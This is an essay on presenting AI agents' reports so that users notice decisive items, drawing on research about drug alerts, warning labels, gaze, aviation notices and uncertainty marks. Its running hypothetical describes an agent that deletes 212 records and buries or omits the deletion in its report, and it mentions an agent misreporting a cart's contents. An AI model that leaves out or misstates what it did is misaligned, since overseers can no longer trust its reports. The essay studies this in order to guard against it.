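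Until 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used its own software, which handled drug interactions in three tiers. It blocked the most dangerous combinations. For those of medium severity, it interrupted the doctor and asked for a reason. For the mildest, it showed a passive notice, which required no response. The hospital then switched to a commercial system that interrupted the doctor for all three tiers and distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) reports that these interruptions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders.

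Doctors' acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, but the old software had given them no choice about accepting those alerts. Acceptance of medium-tier alerts, which are a fairer comparison, fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system's longer list of interactions, many of them trivial, can't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs. For citalopram (an antidepressant) with omeprazole (for stomach acid), it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

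In March 2016 the hospital tried to reverse the damage by hiding the mildest alerts unless the doctor ticked a box to see them. This halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. The change may have looked small to doctors, because they still saw about 28 medication alerts of all kinds, including allergy warnings, per 100 orders, down from 35. Wright and colleagues also suggest that doctors who have lost trust in alerts may not regain it when the number falls. But they think the main causes probably lay in how the new system fitted into the doctors' work. It showed all the alerts together when the doctor was about to sign the orders, and one click dismissed them all.

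Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore saw a similarly small improvement when it stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity in 2014. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before and after the change, focusing on orders that triggered a single alert. Among these orders, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and their acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Some of that rise may not reflect a change in doctors' behavior, because the earlier figure includes intermediate alerts, which doctors may always have accepted less often than severe ones. Acceptance did not rise for the other alerts, staying at 7.7% for duplicate prescriptions and falling from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergies.

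The Baltimore figures also show a possible downside of removing alerts. Doctors cancelled 398 orders after a lone interaction alert in the first period and 175 in the second. Some of the 223 additional cancellations in the first period may have protected a patient, but the study doesn't show how many. A designer who raises the threshold for flagging should review a sample of the items that are no longer flagged.

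The alerts are meant to change what patients receive, but acceptance rates only record clicks. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial with 9,887 intensive care patients in which the software showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Doctors gave 12–14% fewer of those combinations. Five of the nine Dutch units in the trial already had interaction alerts, so the result combines the effect of removing minor alerts with the effect of introducing alerts. At the Australian hospitals, where the alerts were less selective, turning them on made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of the wider research, also links improved or targeted systems to fewer medication errors.

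Both American hospitals cut their alerts after doctors had spent months or years dismissing them, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about a system that flags sparingly from the start. Boston's old software was such a system, and its doctors accepted nearly 30% of the medium alerts. This is a reason for designers to start with few flags and add more only when users turn out to need them. Removing flags later may be hard, and not only because users have learned to dismiss them. Baysari says in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that the team had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to leave their alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts worked.

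### Showing requirements and assumptions

After watching people miss the guessed aquarium price, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better selection of information would help. In their second study, 12 employees of a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They used three kinds of summary, which the researchers had prepared by hand, and could also open the full trace.

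The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification had a checklist of requirements a correct answer had to meet, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
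| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants caught wrong answers most often with the specification, but the percentages correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The 95% confidence intervals for the flowchart (about 22% to 59%) and the specification (about 45% to 81%) overlap. A bigger problem is that each summary came with its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The specification also took longest, partly because participants went back to the full trace more often to understand what the agent had done.

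The participants' explanations are more useful than the percentages. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows mostly sensible steps, and an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong price. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

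For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the full trace, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces, which removed the main weakness of the second study.

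The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so an effect measured in seconds can be compared with one measured on a rating scale. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the plain trace. The difference of 41 seconds is about two thirds of the standard deviation, which was about 62 seconds. After a small correction for sample size, g is −0.65, with the minus sign meaning less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

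Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both were correct answers that participants had rejected when using the plain trace. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the new interface or the plain trace, so in this sample a carefully prepared list of requirements and assumptions did not help them catch more wrong answers.

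When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the plain trace (g = 0.85). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the higher confidence. Users who are wrongly confident are less likely to look again, which could cancel out the benefit of faster checking.

Twelve participants are too few to settle any of this. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, so there may have been no gain. The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, allows anything from a medium-sized loss to a large improvement. The interval for confidence starts at 0.01, barely above zero, and is based on only 11 missed errors with each interface. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which few people would bother to do outside a study.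 This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

### When the agent chooses badly

The researchers placed the check marks by hand but relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. An agent's mistakes can carry over in the same way whenever it sorts its own report. For example, an agent that deletes undated records because it considers them worthless may leave the deletion off its list of important items for the same reason. The user could then be worse off than with an unsorted report, because a short list that looks complete gives them little reason to read on.

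Fixed categories leave less for the agent to decide. Software can recognise a deletion, a payment or a sent email from the command that carries it out, and add it to the list automatically even if the agent considers it unimportant. Similarly, according to Medical Xpress (2024), the Dutch trial's researchers published one list of drug combinations that need alerts in intensive care and another of combinations that don't, so that other hospitals would not have to work this out themselves.

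Categories work less well for assumptions, because no command corresponds to assuming that a family lives outside Washington State. They can also produce false alarms. A rule that lists every deletion will include the agent's temporary files unless the designer exempts files that the agent created. Even experts can find it hard to draw the line. Wright and colleagues note that experts agree about the most and least severe drug interactions but not about many of those in between. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* recommends a working group that adds, edits and deletes alerts, using override rates and feedback from users. An agent's designer could similarly revise the agent's flags using data on which ones users act on, provided that someone also checks whether users were right to ignore the others.

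Whatever the categories miss should still be in the full record, one step away from the list. People do use such a record when it is easy to get to. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, where the trace was in the same interface as the list, all 12 participants consulted its text, compared with half of those in the second study. But a link from a flagged item only helps the user check that item, and nothing on the list prompts them to look for items it omits. A count of the unflagged items by type would help a little, because a user who saw "deletions: 1" would have a reason to open the record.

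A separate program can also check the agent's selection. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest automated judges that track whether the agent has met each requirement and what it has assumed, though they warn that these judges would also make mistakes and need testing. The program should check the results as well as the log, because the log can be wrong, as it was when the agent reported three items in a cart that held two. For the customer file, it could compare the customers in the original files with those in the merged one and find the 212 missing records, even if the agent had never mentioned them.

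A second check adds false alarms. Suppose the agent and the checker each flag 90% of decisive items and 1% of harmless ones, their mistakes are independent, and the user sees whatever either flags. Together they would catch an average of 9.9 of the 10 decisive items among the 1,000, instead of 9. But the number of flags would rise from about 19 to about 30, and the share of flagged items that were decisive would fall from 48% to 33%. If both programs run on the same language model, they will probably overlook some of the same things, and the gain will be smaller. A simple count of records before and after the merge avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model.

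## Where to put the decisive item, and how long the output should be

Sorting the customer file left the user with three items to consider: the deletion, the telephone numbers and the double addresses, which are still items 14, 3 and 17 in the agent's report. Moving them would take the designer almost no effort. The best place for them depends on how people read AI output, which researchers have only recently begun to record.

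### How people read an AI's answer

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected data from 1,336 tasks completed by 59 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each task, the participant picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and rated the answers. Participants saw one answer at a time in 641 tasks and two side by side in 695. About ten times a second, software estimated from the participant's webcam which character they were looking at, and it also recorded the mouse's position.

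On average, participants gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They soon reached the end of short answers and reread parts of them, but they moved through long answers more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. When two answers appeared side by side, participants concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one, but in the left-hand one they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. This is a reason to put a decisive item in the first few lines, though not necessarily at the very start.

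Individual participants differed widely from the average. Some read steadily to the end, others read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer. Putting the decisive item in a better position will do little for the last group.

Webcams measure gaze only roughly. Participants had to calibrate the software before each session, and Chang and colleagues required at least 70% accuracy, a compromise between the quality and quantity of data. They also used large type and wide line spacing to reduce errors. Webcam data can show that people favoured the top of an answer, but probably not whether a particular person read line 14 or stopped at line 13.

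The results may also overstate how thoroughly people read. The researchers looked for participants whose gaze had covered too little of the answers and, after also checking written summaries, removed 24 of the original 83. They planted no decisive items because they aimed to predict which answers people would prefer, so their data can't give a miss rate for the top, middle or bottom of an answer.

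Older eye-tracking research on web pages suggests the same. In 2006, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen described an F-shaped pattern, in which people read across the top of a page, then across a shorter line lower down, and then skim the left-hand edge. People may read an agent's report differently, because a visitor to a web page is often deciding whether to stay, while an agent's user already knows that the report concerns their own files. The pattern also doesn't show which facts people missed, because it only describes where they looked.

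In *Highlighting Validity and Placement of Risk Information*, Hicks (2007) had participants search drug manufacturers' web pages for particular risk terms. They were faster and more accurate when the term was at the top or in the middle of the page than when it was at the bottom. But these participants had been told what to look for. A user who doesn't know that the agent has deleted something has no term to search for and no reason to read as far as the middle.

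### A minute with the customer file

The agent's report has 900 words and 20 items, averaging 45 words each. Adults typically read silently at about 240 words a minute, so a user who starts at the top and stops after a minute has just started item 6. Item 14 begins after 585 words, or nearly two and a half minutes of reading, and the whole report takes three and three-quarter minutes.

Users do not all stop at the same point. Suppose instead that 5% of the remaining readers give up after each item. The share who reach item *n* is then 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, so about 51% reach the deletion at item 14. If 10% give up after each item, only about 25% get that far. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that people read in order, which many of Chang and colleagues' participants did not, but it allows a rough comparison of two remedies. At the 5% rate, cutting the report to 10 items, with the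 deletion now at item 7, raises the share who reach it from 51% to about 74%. Moving the deletion to the top, with all the content kept, means that everyone who starts reading reaches it.

With the three items moved up, the report might begin like this:

> I merged the 4,000 customer records. Three points need your decision, most urgent first.
>
> 1. I deleted 212 records because they had no date. You can restore them within the next seven days.
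> 2. Some customers had two postal addresses. I kept the one entered later.
> 3. Some telephone numbers have the wrong format. I left them unchanged.
>
> The other 17 items below describe the merge you asked for.

The user now finishes reading about the deletion after 32 words, or eight seconds, instead of 630 words. The whole opening takes about 17 seconds. If the other 17 items are unchanged, the report is still more than 800 words long, so nearly all of the improvement comes from changing the order.

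The top of the text is the right place only if the user sees it first. Many coding agents print their output in a terminal window, where earlier lines scroll out of sight. When the agent finishes, the user is looking at the last lines, so the three items belong there.

### Before the instructions or among them

Researchers who study product warnings have argued for decades over whether a warning should come before the instructions for use or among them. Wogalter and colleagues called the findings "equivocal" in their 2002 review. Experiments by Wogalter and others, published in 1985 and 1987, supported putting warnings before the instructions, while Paul Frantz's work in 1993 and 1994 supported putting them among the instructions.

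Frantz's experiments, which Pobojewski, in *Product warning labels*, describes, are the more useful ones here because they reveal how people use a label. Frantz told 80 students that the study was about background music and household tasks. A hidden camera filmed them as they unclogged a sink with a drain cleaner and applied a sealant to a wooden plant stand. Some of the labels had a separate warning section, as commercial labels do, while others had the same information in the directions for use. Moving information into the directions raised the share of students who read it from 48% to 82%. (The article says that the number "more than doubled", but it rose by a factor of 1.7.)

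The students scanned the label for whatever would help them finish the task and ignored the rest. Putting warnings in a separate section, even a prominent one, makes it easier for such readers to skip them.

A study of mock magazine advertisements for drugs, summarised by Hicks, found the opposite. Readers learned more about a drug's risks when the risks were separated from the benefits and stood out more. Because the two changes came together, the separation may not have helped by itself. The readers also had no task to complete, so they had less reason to skip anything. Prior knowledge may matter too. In *The effects of knowledge type and warning format on attention*, Benysh hypothesised that as people get to know a procedure better, putting warnings within the instructions has less effect and making them conspicuous has more.

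The two positions in the older dispute are easier to reconcile than they look. A warning before the instructions and a warning within them both reach people before they act, and neither requires them to consult another part of the label. Frantz's result does, however, expose a weakness in the new opening of the customer report. The user opens the report to find out whether the merge worked. The first sentence answers that question, and a user who wanted nothing else can stop there. The agent could put the deletion in the answer itself:

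> I merged the 4,000 customer records, but I deleted 212 of them because they had no date. You can restore them for the next seven days.

Now the user cannot learn that the merge worked without at least glancing at the mention of the deletion. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents' reports, but the experiment would be easy to run.

The new opening also uses a numbered list, for which the evidence is mixed. Wogalter and colleagues cite studies in which people searched lists faster than paragraphs and complied with the lists more often. In Frantz's experiments, numbering the directions made no significant difference.

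The review says more firmly that warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment it cites, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with. For an agent's user, the hazard is what they do next, such as sending a mailing from the merged file or letting seven days go by. A user who gets a notification that the job is done and goes straight to the file won't see the report, however well the designer has ordered it. The designer should therefore also mention the deletion beside the link that opens the file.

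### Questions that went unanswered

Designers often let an agent mention its doubts wherever they come up in a long answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a likely drawback of this from the development of a health chatbot at Google. The chatbot asked users questions so that it could give more relevant advice. These questions are decisive items, because the user should respond to them and the quality of the next answer depends on the response.

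In the first study, ten people discussed their own symptoms with two prototypes. One gave an immediate answer and then asked questions, and nine of the ten people answered at least one. The other asked questions for at least four turns before it offered any answer, and all ten people replied. In the second study, a new prototype put its questions sometimes at the end of a long answer and sometimes in the middle. Only one person in ten answered a question directly. The others typically asked about something else or requested more detail.

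Some participants in the second study did not notice the questions. Others noticed them but did not think they needed to reply. One said, "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about." Participants in this study were also more likely to report scanning the answers than those in the first, who more often read the whole text.

The drop from nine in ten to one in ten may not be due only to where the chatbot put its questions, because the two studies also used different chatbots, whose answers differed in length. Everyone in the first study wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, which invites questions from the chatbot, while some in the second wanted to know about treatments or how to manage a condition they already had. Each figure also comes from only about ten people.

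Sayres and colleagues then put their chatbot's questions in a fixed place, and in the last of their four studies they showed the questions and the answer in separate columns. The 130 participants answered these questions much more often than an ordinary chatbot's. But about 90% of the ordinary chatbot's first replies contained no questions, so the comparison is weak evidence that the columns helped.

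Participants in the second study tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers, even though they scanned them and missed the questions. Asking people how long an answer should be would therefore not have exposed the problem.

### Length and density

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) examined more than 84,000 conversations about finance or health with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, looking for two signs that long answers cause trouble. One was users repeating or rephrasing an earlier request, and the other was users asking for clarification because an answer had confused them.

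In both finance and health, users were less likely to repeat a request when answers were longer. Each additional word in the average answer was associated with about 0.3% lower odds of a repeated request, which compounds to odds about a quarter lower for 100 extra words (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

The relationship between answer length and requests for clarification was more complicated and depended on information density. Wang and colleagues measured density as the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by the number of other words. "The agent deleted the records that had no date" has a density of 1.25 (5/4), while "The agent deleted undated records" has a density of 4 (4/1). In the finance conversations, longer answers went with fewer requests for clarification when density was low and more when it was high. In their model, the two trends cross at about 150 to 200 words, but the researchers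 warn against treating this as a general threshold. The health conversations did not show the same pattern.

In both fields, a more varied vocabulary in short answers went with fewer repeated requests, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer.

None of this shows that length or density causes misunderstanding. A hard question may lead to both a long, dense answer and misunderstanding, however the chatbot words its reply. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the topic and the user's goal, but two questions about investments can differ greatly in difficulty. They also tested five combinations of features in each of six models, so a few results could be significant by chance.

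The measures have a more basic limitation for designers of agent reports, because people repeat a request or ask for clarification only when they realize that something is wrong. A user who stops reading at item 5 doesn't ask what item 14 means, so long reports could cause users to miss many items without affecting these measures.

In an experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, Friedman and colleagues varied the length of an AI's explanations. When the AI's reasoning was wrong, people detected the error more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones. Perhaps a very short explanation leaves out the faulty step and a very long one makes it hard to find. If so, cutting every report to a couple of sentences would be a mistake, especially when the user has to judge the agent's reasoning as well as learn what it did.

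For the customer file, this evidence supports a short opening in full sentences, with the rest of the report underneath. Compressing item 14 to "212 undated recs del., 7d restore" would save the reader a few seconds but make misreading more likely. The designer could also hide the other 17 items behind a link, but should assume that many users will never open it. Hicks cites research in which people were less likely to find information with each additional click. In Sayres and colleagues' third study, some participants did not realize at first that they could expand a collapsed answer. A link may therefore be acceptable for the column order of the merged file, but not for the deletion.

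### The runway closure on page 8

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 from Toronto was approaching San Francisco with 140 people on board. A controller had cleared it to land on the right-hand of two parallel runways, but the pilots lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. They flew over the first airliner and broke off the landing. Nobody was hurt, but the plane came within about 60 feet of the ground before it climbed away.

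The airport had closed the left-hand runway that night and turned off its lights. The pilots did not have this in mind and expected to see two runways. They mistook the right-hand runway for the left-hand one, and the taxiway beyond it for the runway they wanted.

The pilots had two opportunities to learn that a runway was closed, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018). The first was the flight release, a 27-page package of route, weather and airport information that they received before take-off. The notice of the closure was on page 8, the second page of notices. The abbreviations for "runway" and "closed" were in bold, and a red label marked the notice as new. The first officer could not recall reviewing it. The captain said he had seen it, but he flew the approach as if both runways were open.

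The second opportunity was a text message about airport conditions that reached the cockpit about 35 minutes before the incident. It was 14 unbroken lines of capitals in a single font, and the notice of the runway closure ran from the end of line 8 into line 9. Both pilots remembered reviewing the message, but neither remembered that notice.

The NTSB concludes that the presentation did not convey how important the closure was. It cites the serial position effect, the tendency to remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle. It also suggests that pilots may miss a relevant notice among less relevant ones, of which this flight had a great many. *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (2018), a blog account of the board's public meeting, recalls someone estimating that the crew would have needed 20 minutes to read and understand all the notices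 for the flight. The first officer used to circle or highlight important items on paper, but the airline had recently switched to tablets that did not allow this. The airline added the feature after the incident.

Poor placement was only one of several causes. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours, and it was almost 3 a.m. in Toronto. The first officer had landed at the airport two nights earlier, shortly before the runway closed, and the captain had never seen the runway dark. The pilots had also failed to set up a radio guidance system that would have shown they were off course. Later flights overwrote the cockpit recording, so much of the account depends on what the pilots remembered. No one can know whether they would have landed normally if the closure had been listed on page 1.

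The two pilots may also have needed different remedies. If the first officer never read the notice, putting it on page 1 might have helped. The captain, by his own account, read it but could not recall it hours later. He needed a conspicuous reminder during the approach. The text message came at the right time, but the closure was hard to spot in the middle of a block of capitals. The NTSB points out that line breaks could have grouped the related information. It recommended that the US aviation regulator have experts review how pilots receive such information, publish guidance and work with airlines to apply it.

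In the customer file example, putting the deletion first helps a user who would otherwise have stopped at item 5. If the serial position effect holds for agents' reports, a user who reads all 20 items will also remember the deletion more easily. But a user who means to restore the records later in the week could still forget to do so, wherever the deletion appears in the report.

### A survey that found no effect of placement

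Not every study has found that placement matters. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. After each passage, participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

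| Disclaimer | Mean rated influence (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold type at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

Placement had no statistically significant effect, but the first row casts doubt on the whole measure. When a passage had no disclaimer, participants still rated the disclaimer's influence at about 3.1, although an accurate rating would have been 1. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier passages, or may have chosen the middle of the scale because the question made no sense. We can therefore learn very little from the banner's rating of 3.26 about whether people noticed it.

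Even with a better measure, it would be unclear how widely the result applies. The disclaimers were general statements, such as "This is general information, not medical advice", that didn't call for any particular action. Todkar had also removed the banner's red border after a pilot test because it was distracting, which may have made the banner easier to overlook. Most importantly, the passages were only about 80 to 110 words long, so a participant reading at an ordinary speed would have reached even a disclaimer at the end in less than half a minute. The survey therefore doesn't show whether placement matters in a 900-word report, which takes almost four minutes to read.

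## Making the item stand out and saying what is at stake

Users who jump around the page may miss the line about the deletion even at the top of the customer-file report, and others may read it and later forget it. The designer can also change how the line looks and what it says.

### One bold line or twenty

Salience is how strongly something draws attention compared with its surroundings. Psychologists study it by timing people as they look for a target among other shapes. People find one red letter among green ones about as fast when there are forty letters as when there are five. If the target shares its colour with some of the other letters and its shape with the rest, finding it takes them longer with every extra letter. People also take longer when the target looks more like its neighbours.

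Bold type therefore works better the less of it a report contains. A user who glances down the page will probably see the deletion if it is the only bold line, but if all 20 items are bold, it stands out no more than if none were. Suppose the deletion is in bold and a hurried user reads three bold lines at random. If the report has six bold lines, the chance that the user reads about the deletion is 50%, and if it has 20, the chance is 15%. Language models often begin every item in a list with a bold label, which makes any bold warning in the same report easier to miss.

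A line can also stand out because of its content. The *Doctor Who* quotation that most of the physicians spotted was in the same typeface as the rest of the radiology report.

Contrast also helps memory. In 1933, the German psychologist Hedwig von Restorff showed that people remember an item better if it differs from the rest of a list, as a number does among nonsense syllables. This isolation effect occurred even when the odd item came near the start, before anyone could tell that the rest of the list would be uniform, so surprise at first sight can't fully explain it. The odd item may be easier to recall because fewer similar items compete with it. Contrast could therefore help a user who plans to restore the records later in the week. However, the classic experiments used short lists, so the size of the benefit in a 900-word report is unknown.

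Making something more conspicuous can also backfire if it ends up looking like something people have learned to skip. In 1998, Jan Benway and David Lane of Rice University had people look for information on web pages. Many found ordinary text links but missed the information when it was in a large, colourful banner. Benway and Lane called this banner blindness. Users could also skip a coloured box above an agent's report, especially if earlier boxes contained only the warning that AI can make mistakes. Bolding a few words in the sentence about how the merge went is probably safer, since the user wants to read that sentence anyway.

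### Signal words and colours

Standards for product labels are meant to give emphasis a fixed meaning. The American standard, ANSI Z535, puts a signal word in a coloured panel. "Danger", on red, means that a hazard will kill or seriously injure people who don't avoid it, and "Warning", on orange, means that it could. "Caution", on yellow, covers possible minor or moderate injuries. "Notice", on blue, covers matters other than injury, such as property damage. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes guidance from Wogalter for computer security that also matches colour to the level of risk.

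On this scale, the loss of 212 customer records is a "notice". An agent that headed it "DANGER" would have no stronger word left for anything worse. People usually rank "danger" above the other words but often do not distinguish "warning" from "caution". At Brigham and Women's Hospital, doctors accepted fewer drug alerts once alerts of every severity tier interrupted them, even though colours and labels showed how severe each alert was.

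A signal word doesn't tell the user what happened either. "Deleted" is as short as "Warning" and says more.

### The misspelled publisher

Emphasis can work well the first time and then stop working. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested ways of drawing the eye to the one field that mattered in a security dialog. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to try three online games. The website for the third game, which the researchers secretly ran, displayed an imitation Windows dialog asking for permission to install software. For some participants the publisher was "Microsoft Corporation", and for others it was "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with a second "i" and zeros in place of the letter "o".

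The dialog came in 12 designs, and 2,277 people reached it. One design printed the publisher's name in yellow on black. Several others disabled the install option until users had waited or done something. One of these moved a yellow highlight slowly from the option to the publisher's name and made users wait five seconds. Another required them to drag the mouse across the name, and a third required them to retype it.

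A separate experiment with 872 people tested the effect of repetition. Participants had five minutes to click "yes" in as many dialogs as they could, while a status line counted their clicks. After about 22 dialogs, the line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early." The last column of the table gives the share who pressed No the first time this instruction appeared.

| Design | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Followed the new instruction at once |
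|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 13% |
| Yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 19% |
| Moving highlight and wait | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Drag the mouse across | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype | 60% | 32% | 73% |

In the plain dialog, the misspelling made almost no difference to installations. Yellow text cut installations from the false publisher by about a third without deterring people from installing from the real one. For people who saw the dialog only once, yellow text worked nearly as well as the designs that held them back. After repetition, it was hardly better than plain text, while those designs still worked for more than half of the participants.

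The last column may overstate how well the designs that held people back worked. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that participants who found these designs annoying had more reason to try "no" as soon as it became available. Participants who missed the instruction also risked only a few more minutes of clicking. Even so, the gap is large. Users who see one emphasised line a month resemble the participants in the first experiment, but they may come to resemble those in the second if they see several a day.

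Making people look at information does not guarantee that they register it. Thirty-one people retyped the name "Miicr0s0ft" and still installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of them could pick that name out of a list, but eight could not.

### Marking the words a model was unsure of

The agent can report the deletion, but other decisive items are mistakes it has not detected. For these, software might mark the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. The easiest method uses the probability that the language model gave each word as it wrote. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) shaded words pink if this probability was below about 61% (a natural logarithm of −0.5) and red if it was below about 37% (a natural logarithm of −1).

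The experiment compared the shading with two other aids: a general disclaimer at the end of every answer, which told people to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem, and advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from the model GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. The figures below cover the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

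| Aid | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% |
| General disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Shaded words | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

With shaded words, people accepted 38% of the wrong advice instead of 56%, but they also seem to have rejected more of the right advice, though that change was not statistically significant. They gained more confidence from wrong decisions than from right ones.

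Surprisingly, the general disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04). But this was one of 36 comparisons with the unaided group, and the result did not recur with the jars. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it, 74% followed good advice there with the disclaimer, compared with 80% without it, and 47% rejected bad advice, compared with 39%. Neither difference was significant. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that it would keep its effect in long use.

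A newer experiment found that shading words to show uncertainty can make people agree with an AI more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants agreed with 67.4% of the answers when they saw no sign of uncertainty and 73.0% when words were shaded. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both for right answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and for wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the shading did not help people tell them apart. Perhaps participants took the unshaded words as verified. The two experiments used different tasks and displays, so it is hard to say why shading made people warier in the earlier one and more trusting in this one.

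Villavicencio and colleagues also tried a diagram with a separate uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning. Agreement hardly changed, but participants opened the linked sources for about 32% of questions instead of 56%. They seem to have used the scores instead of checking.

One problem is that the probability of a word is not the probability that a statement is true. After "I deleted 212 undated", a model may assign similar probabilities to "records" and "entries", although either word would be correct. It may also assign a high probability to a false figure.

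### Marks based on evidence

Marks work better when they come from comparing an answer with its sources. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write answers about fictional company documents and planted errors in most of the answers. GPT-5 then compared each sentence with the documents. Twelve people used the answers to complete 960 short quizzes and could open the documents at any time.

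Quiz accuracy was 78.1% without marks and 84.4% when suspect sentences were marked in a single colour. It was 87.5% with two colours, one for sentences that contradicted the documents and one for sentences the documents did not support, although this further gain could be due to chance. Adding a written explanation of each mark gave 86.9%. Participants still ranked the version with explanations as the most useful. They also opened the documents less often with it (9 times per 20 answers, compared with 12 for the two colours alone), but the evidence for this difference is weak. Asking users which display they prefer would probably have led a designer to the wrong conclusion about whether the explanations helped.

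These conditions favored the marks. The checker flagged all 104 false sentences and only 19 of the 501 true ones, so 85% of its flags were correct. But one sentence in six was false. If only one in a hundred were false and the checker performed equally well, about 21% of its flags would be correct. The errors were also easy for the checker to find, because the researchers had planted them and the same model had written the text. A checker for an agent's report would have to compare each statement with the files, the shopping cart or the test results, which is harder when these sources are large or have changed.

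### "I'm not sure, but"

An agent can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

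| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had rejected its answer. The first-person hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52% without reducing acceptance of right ones. Overall accuracy rose significantly with this hedge, from 63.9% to 72.8%, but not with the impersonal one. People without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

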